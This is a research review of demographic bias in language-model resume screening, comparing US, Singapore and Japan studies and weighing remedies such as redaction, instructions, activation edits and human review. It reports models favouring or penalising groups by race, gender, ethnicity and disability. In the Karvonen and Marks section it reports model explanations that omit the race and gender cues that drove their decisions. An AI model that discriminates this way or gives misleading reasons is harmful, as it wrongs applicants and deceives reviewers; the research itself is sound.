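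In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. The models chose among invented candidates for 177 American occupations, and each profile explicitly stated the candidate's race and gender. Post-training raised the advantage of women by 396 percent and that of Black candidates by 413 percent. The base models chose women about 2.6 percent more often than equally qualified men, and the post-trained versions chose them about 13 percent more often. Black candidates' advantage over white candidates grew from about 2 percent to about 10 percent.

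This supports the idea that post-training matters, but "overcorrection" is a less fitting word for its effect. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so post-training enlarged an existing preference rather than reversing an opposite one. It also made the models much more sensitive to qualifications, whose weights rose by 235 to 352 percent. Base models choose almost at random, so every influence on them looks small. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew by only roughly 10 to 50 percent.

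A result for disabled candidates suggests that the content of the training data matters too. Post-training increased the models' penalty for disability. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the safety training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully public. Examples that argued for the equal standing of disabled people were 34 percent rarer than those about gender and 40 percent rarer than those about race. If a group benefits only when the training data contains such examples about it, Malay and Indian Singaporeans might benefit very little, since American debates about race rarely concern them. This is a guess, as nobody seems to have counted how often these groups appear in the data.

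Bone and colleagues made the same comparison with ten other pairs of models, but signalled race and gender through names. Post-training moved the models towards Black candidates by only 1.5 percentage points, towards women by 1.1, and against older applicants by 3.6. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast between them fits what Castleman and colleagues found when they replaced names with awards. Models seem to show larger preferences when a resume states a candidate's group openly than when it hints at it.

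### Why Singapore looks different

White men offer the most direct comparison because both the Singapore resumes and those of Castleman and colleagues include them. They ranked last in the American tests but near the top in Singapore. At least two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.1, were tested in both studies, so a fixed preference for or against white men can't explain both results.

Nor do the Singapore models simply mark down minorities. Caucasians are a smaller group there than Malays or Indians, yet they finished above both.

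Training against American biases could explain the difference if it mainly helps Black Americans and women. The comparisons of base and post-trained models support part of this explanation, but only for American groups. No one appears to have run the Singapore resumes through a base model and its post-trained version. Even if post-training didn't help Malay applicants, that wouldn't explain why they did worse than Chinese applicants. That gap would need another cause, such as the language line or the missing club titles.

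The markers may matter more, because an award from a Black professionals' association makes race explicit, and post-training may have taught the model to be generous in such cases. A Singaporean who lists Malay and a bake sale may not trigger the same response, even though a model could usually guess the applicant's ethnicity if asked. Castleman and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing names with awards, but they had no applicants whose race showed only in hobbies or languages. The Sydney study graded its markers by how openly they signaled identity and found no consistent preference at any level. That counts somewhat against the idea, though the study's models were small.

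A study from Japan suggests that a change of country doesn't by itself reverse the preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had five models score 60 resumes in Japanese, each with twelve male and twelve female names. Women hold only about 11 percent of management posts in Japan, but the models scored resumes with female names 0.16 points higher than those with male names on a scale from 1 to 10, equivalent to about 1.8 points out of 100. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference. The resumes were Western ones rewritten in the standard Japanese format, so they test Japanese names and wording better than Japanese careers. Still, female names raised scores in this study, whereas women scored slightly lower than men in the Singapore scoring test, where hobbies and clubs indicated gender.

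The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) told six small models each candidate's race and varied the advertisement. When it welcomed under-represented groups, the models favoured non-white candidates, by up to 2.03 points on a ten-point scale for Google's Gemma 3. When it asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities, Mistral's model scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower. American advertisements often include an equal opportunity statement. If Singaporean ones do so less often, that could explain some of the difference between the countries. Both teams could check this in the job descriptions they already have.

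None of these studies tests both countries' groups and markers on the same models, and Tan and colleagues warn against assuming that their markers or disparities would carry over to another country. A useful next test would add American-style awards to the Singapore resumes. A Malay applicant could hold a prize from an association of Malay professionals, and a Chinese applicant the same prize from a Chinese association, with English as the only language on both resumes. If the models then favored the Malay applicants, how openly the marker signals ethnicity would explain much of the difference between the countries. If the Malay applicants still ranked last, the models would probably be treating Malay Singaporeans differently from Black Americans, and testing the base versions of the same models could show whether post-training was responsible.

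## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

An employer can stop a model from reacting to languages and hobbies by deleting them from every resume, but then loses any information they gave about the applicant. Edits to a model's internal activity have worked well in tests with American groups. Written explanations, instructions against bias and human reviewers are less dependable.

### Deleting the lines

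Languages are the obvious thing to delete first from the Singapore resumes. The language line alone put the Chinese version ahead in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested with it, so deleting it from every resume would remove that lead. The clubs and volunteering would remain, though, and Chen and Xiao showed that these can reveal ethnicity by themselves. Neither team ran a hiring test on the Singapore resumes with only the languages removed, so nobody knows how much of the gap between groups would remain.

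Deleting the whole section on languages, clubs and hobbies eliminates the effect for these invented resumes, because they are otherwise identical. On real resumes, job titles and place names would still reveal some applicants' race or gender.

How much useful information redaction removes depends on the applicant as well as on whether the job needs a second language. A school leaver with no work history may have only a club presidency as evidence that she has been trusted with responsibility, while an accountant with ten years' experience would lose little. Tan and colleagues accept that fuller redaction could take legitimate information away from reviewers.

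Deleting only the sentences that suggest an ethnic background could be worse than deleting nothing. A Vietnamese applicant would lose her paragraph about the new year market, while an Anglo applicant would keep his about the surf club. When forced to choose, Chen and Xiao's models tended to pick a resume that had the section, so losing the paragraph could put her at a disadvantage regardless of her background. An employer who deletes the section should therefore delete it for everyone.

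Rewriting clues might lose less useful information than deleting them. "President of the Chinese chess club" could become "president of a student club", which keeps the evidence of leadership and removes the clue. Someone would have to do the rewriting, though, and a language model may add clues of its own, as the models that wrote German resumes for Leininger and colleagues did with *Fachkraft*. Neither the Singapore nor the Sydney team tested rewriting.

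### When redaction removes an advantage

Redaction helps a group only if the screener was treating that group badly. The Australian government found this when it tested anonymous applications on its own staff. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to shortlist five of 16 invented CVs for a senior post.

One of the three groups of reviewers saw anonymous CVs, with each candidate labelled only by a number. The other two groups saw names, and the researchers swapped the candidates' genders between them, so that Gary Richards in one group was Wendy Richards in the other. Some names suggested an Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern background, and a ticked box at the top of one CV identified the candidate as Indigenous.

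| Candidate | Change in the chance of being shortlisted when reviewers saw the identity |
|---|---|
| Women | +2.9% |
| Men | −3.2% |
| Minority men | +5.8% |
| Minority women | +8.6% |
| Indigenous man | +9.4% |
| Indigenous woman | +22.2% |

The reviewers slightly favoured women and minorities, and anonymity removed this advantage. Both gender results were statistically significant, but among the individual minority candidates, only the result for the Indigenous woman was. The gender effects were small. When a reviewer picks five of 16 candidates, the average candidate has a 31 percent chance of being picked, so if the figures are relative changes, a woman's name raised that chance by only about one percentage point.

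Behaviour differed considerably between workplaces. Reviewers in one agency were 55.4 percent more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify the candidates, while reviewers in some other agencies showed no significant preference. The participants knew they were in a study and that no real job was at stake, which may have made them more generous. Hiscox and colleagues found the same results after excluding the few participants who might have guessed the study's purpose, but they acknowledge that a trial in real recruitment would provide stronger evidence.

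Hiding identities has helped elsewhere. Hiscox and colleagues cite a study of American orchestras in which auditions behind a screen raised women's likelihood of selection by 25 to 40 percent. They also cite an earlier Australian experiment in which employers discriminated against ethnic minorities applying for entry-level jobs. Anonymous applications might well have helped there.

The same reasoning applies to models. Most recent American chat models have favoured women, and many have favoured Black-sounding names, so deleting names would probably lower those applicants' chances a little. Deleting languages from resumes in Singapore should help Malay and Indian applicants relative to Chinese ones. An employer who wants no preference in any direction would welcome both changes, but one trying to hire more women would need to know whether the model favours women or men before redacting anything.

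### Asking the model for reasons

Rationale prompting means asking a model to explain its judgement briefly before giving it, in the hope that the model will then stick to relevant reasons. Tan and colleagues ran both their tests twice on all eighteen models, once asking for only the answer and once asking for two or three sentences of explanation first.

| Test and measure | Without reasons | With reasons | Models that improved | Models that got worse | p-value |
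|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, disparity | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| Pairs, deviation | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 | 0.238 |
| Scores, disparity | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 | 0.815 |
| Scores, deviation | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |

All four averages got worse. The largest change was in the deviation for scores, and it means that a group's resumes reached the top score in about 24 percent of jobs instead of 30 percent. Nine models improved on that measure and nine got worse, but the average deviation rose because the models that got worse changed more than those that improved.

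The p-values come from a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, not its size. If explanations made no difference, each model would be as likely to improve as to get worse. Eighteen models would then split at least as unevenly as twelve to six about 24 percent of the time, which is the 0.238 in the table. A significant result would have required at least fourteen of the eighteen models to move the same way.

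An employer cannot count on explanations to reduce bias, since on each measure at least half the models got worse. Tan and colleagues similarly call the method unreliable and dependent on the model. The evidence doesn't show that explanations increase bias, but with only eighteen models, it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Explanations also make each request slower and more expensive. They might still be worth having if they showed a reviewer what drove the decision, but the evidence on that is discouraging.

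### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. In the Singapore study, telling four models to give identical candidates identical scores barely changed the average disparity. Such instructions had worked better in earlier studies that used American names, and Karvonen and Marks tested whether they would still work under more realistic conditions.

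One study tested four instructions on 111 real resumes from information technology. The first was a short reminder of discrimination law, and the second was a long warning about legal consequences. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring in detail. With a plain request, all four reduced the gaps between groups to nearly zero.

The researchers then added ordinary details about an employer, taken from Meta's public careers page, and kept the instructions against bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash now invited Black applicants to interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same resume. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, rose from 2 points to 11. The gap reached 15 points in some combinations of model, employer and instruction.

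Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear. The gap came back when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top tenth of candidates. An employer who tested the models before tightening the standard would not have detected it.

The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's page and ran the test again. Those phrases had seemed a likely reason the gaps favoured Black applicants and women.

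Karvonen and Marks found a similar preference without using names. They added a line such as "Active Member, Morehouse College Alumni Tech Network" to anonymous resumes. Some resumes named Morehouse or Howard, which are historically Black, and others named Emory or Georgetown, which are mostly white universities in the same two cities and of broadly similar standing. Open models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. This result is the closest to the clubs and hobbies of the Singapore resumes, because a line that ordinary redaction would leave in changed who got an interview. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or a field of study.

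A reviewer who read only the models' explanations would have had no reason to suspect this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words about race and gender, had GPT-4o read them as well, and found no mention of either. They then checked Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a test where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. They concentrated on the 63 resumes where changing the applicant's group had reversed the decision, and again found no mention of race or gender.

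Developers have since released newer models, so the sizes of these gaps may be out of date. But an instruction that works in a short test prompt can probably still fail once someone pastes in the company description.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Part of the difference between the lists for a Black applicant and a white applicant follows a consistent pattern, and the method flattens that pattern while the model is working. For race, it goes like this:

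1. Give the model many short invented scenarios about Black people and white people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. The result, *u*, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
3. Multiply each group's average by *u*, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives one reading for each group. The midpoint between the two readings is *b*.
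4. When the model screens a resume, shift every activation *v* along *u* until its reading equals *b*:

> v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the average reading is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. Activations with readings of 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4, so they no longer differ along *u*. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same, including whatever the model has computed about the applicant's experience.

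Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both shifts to every word at every layer. If the race and gender directions overlap, the shifts interfere slightly, and the readings end up close to the midpoints but not exactly on them.

In tests on four open models, the gaps that remained after the edit were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also shrank the preference for applicants from Howard and Morehouse, even though the direction came from unrelated scenarios that didn't involve those colleges. This is the paper's best evidence that the models had been reacting to race and not just to the colleges' other qualities.

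The main cost was some general ability, which they measured with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Three of the four models lost little, but Gemma 3 12B lost nearly four points. Where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percent. A cruder version of the edit, which set the reading to zero instead of the midpoint, made the Gemma 3 models stop giving usable answers.

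Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when requests were worded differently. The newer edit did carry over from invented scenarios to real resumes. But most of the tests had no detailed job description, and they covered only Black and white applicants, and men and women.

The method also requires access to the model's internals. An employer can use it on an open model running on its own machines, but only the developer could use it on a commercial model reached over the internet.

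To try this edit in Singapore, a researcher would first have to find directions for Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants, ideally from names, so that the directions didn't also capture the usefulness of Mandarin. If the edit removed the Chinese applicants' lead, the models had probably been reacting to ethnicity. Otherwise, club titles or language skills would be more likely explanations, and an edit aimed at ethnicity would be the wrong remedy.

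### Ties, and tests on an employer's own vacancies

Letting a model declare a tie prevents it from picking a winner without a reason, and no information is lost. The employer still has to fill the interview slot, so something else, such as a lottery or a person, must then decide. Allowing ties also doesn't remove every preference, as the Singapore results show.

The instructions, the employer and the model all change the result, so an employer learns most from testing the exact system it plans to use. Tan and colleagues recommend doing this before deployment and monitoring the system afterwards. For each vacancy, Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose checking the wording of the advertisement, running the model on matched candidates from different groups, and flagging any selection-rate ratio below four-fifths.

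The test should include the job advertisement because its wording can change the scores. In one study, words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores that six small models gave to women, and words like "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. However, the effect came mainly from stating the candidate's group outright. An employer that redacts its resumes should therefore test with the kinds of clues that remain after redaction. A test that states the group outright may show a bias that doesn't occur with the employer's redacted resumes.

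Such a test needs a fair number of resumes, because a model's scores vary between runs. With GPT-6 Luna's standard deviation of 4.1 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.1 × √2, or about 5.8 points. To estimate the average gap between two groups to within half a point either way, an employer would need:

> pairs of scores ≈ (1.96 × 5.8 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 520

A model can produce these scores quickly and cheaply. It is harder to write markers that signal different ethnicities but the same prestige, and even the research teams did not fully manage this. If a test finds a gap, the employer still has to change the model, the instructions or the resumes, then test again.

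### A person who checks the model's advice

Many employers rely on human review as a safeguard. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues that the article describes, tested how well this safeguard works.

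The researchers recruited 528 Americans through an online platform. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. All five candidates were men. Two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, but other people had rated the work histories of the first four as about equally good.

The resumes signalled race through both names and clubs. An Asian candidate might be treasurer of an Asian student union and belong to a Chinese American heritage club. A white candidate would hold a similar post in a student union with no race in its title and belong to something like an English American society. These entries indicate background much more explicitly than most of the Singapore markers do.

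The participants believed that an AI had recommended some of the candidates, but the researchers had set the recommendations themselves. Since everyone chose three people and the analysis left out anyone who picked the unqualified one, each shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing a white majority |
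|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups alike when they had no advice, but largely copied biased advice when they were given it. The often-quoted figure of 90 percent comes from the last two rows, where the advice was as one-sided as possible. With moderately biased advice, the figure was about 75 percent, almost exactly the rate in the recommendations, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute the 90 percent figure to this condition.

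Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them. When the advice favoured only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percent less likely to choose a majority of white candidates than with no advice. Hiring experience did not help predict who would resist the advice. However, participants were not selected for being recruiters, and Wilson and colleagues recommend further work with experienced professionals.

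The four good candidates were equally qualified, so following the model's recommendation was a reasonable way to choose between them, and it didn't make anyone's shortlist worse. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a weaker candidate because a model recommended one. But the Singapore models' preferences appeared when candidates were equally qualified, and a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time can't see that such choices keep favoring the same group.

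Wilson and colleagues tested one countermeasure by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This shifted choices by about 13 percent towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

A simpler safeguard would be to have reviewers choose before they see the model's choice. This is promising because the participants chose evenly when they had no advice, but the experiment did not test it as a remedy. It would also use up most of the time the software is meant to save.

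### What the law covers

The Singapore Government Gazette's *Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (2025) protects language ability, one of the markers used in these tests, alongside race, religion and sex. This covers speaking, reading, writing or understanding any language. An employer that marks an applicant down for not knowing Mandarin may therefore be breaking the law, even if ethnicity played no part, unless the job cannot reasonably be done without it. Colleagues speaking Mandarin to each other is not enough to meet that exception. The Act also covers traits that the decision-maker only suspects or assumes, which would include a recruiter's guess from a hobby, but it leaves open whether a guess inside a language model counts. It exempts employers with fewer than 25 staff. Tay (2025), in *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027*, reported that the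 rules should take effect at the end of 2027.

New York City and the European Union regulate the software more directly. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it can reveal a gap among real applicants but cannot show whether qualifications, languages or hobbies caused it. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi list the resulting duties, which include documented risk management and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, argues that such rules fall short when they rely on human oversight. An employer could meet an oversight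 requirement by having someone approve each shortlist, but that person might accept the model's preferences.
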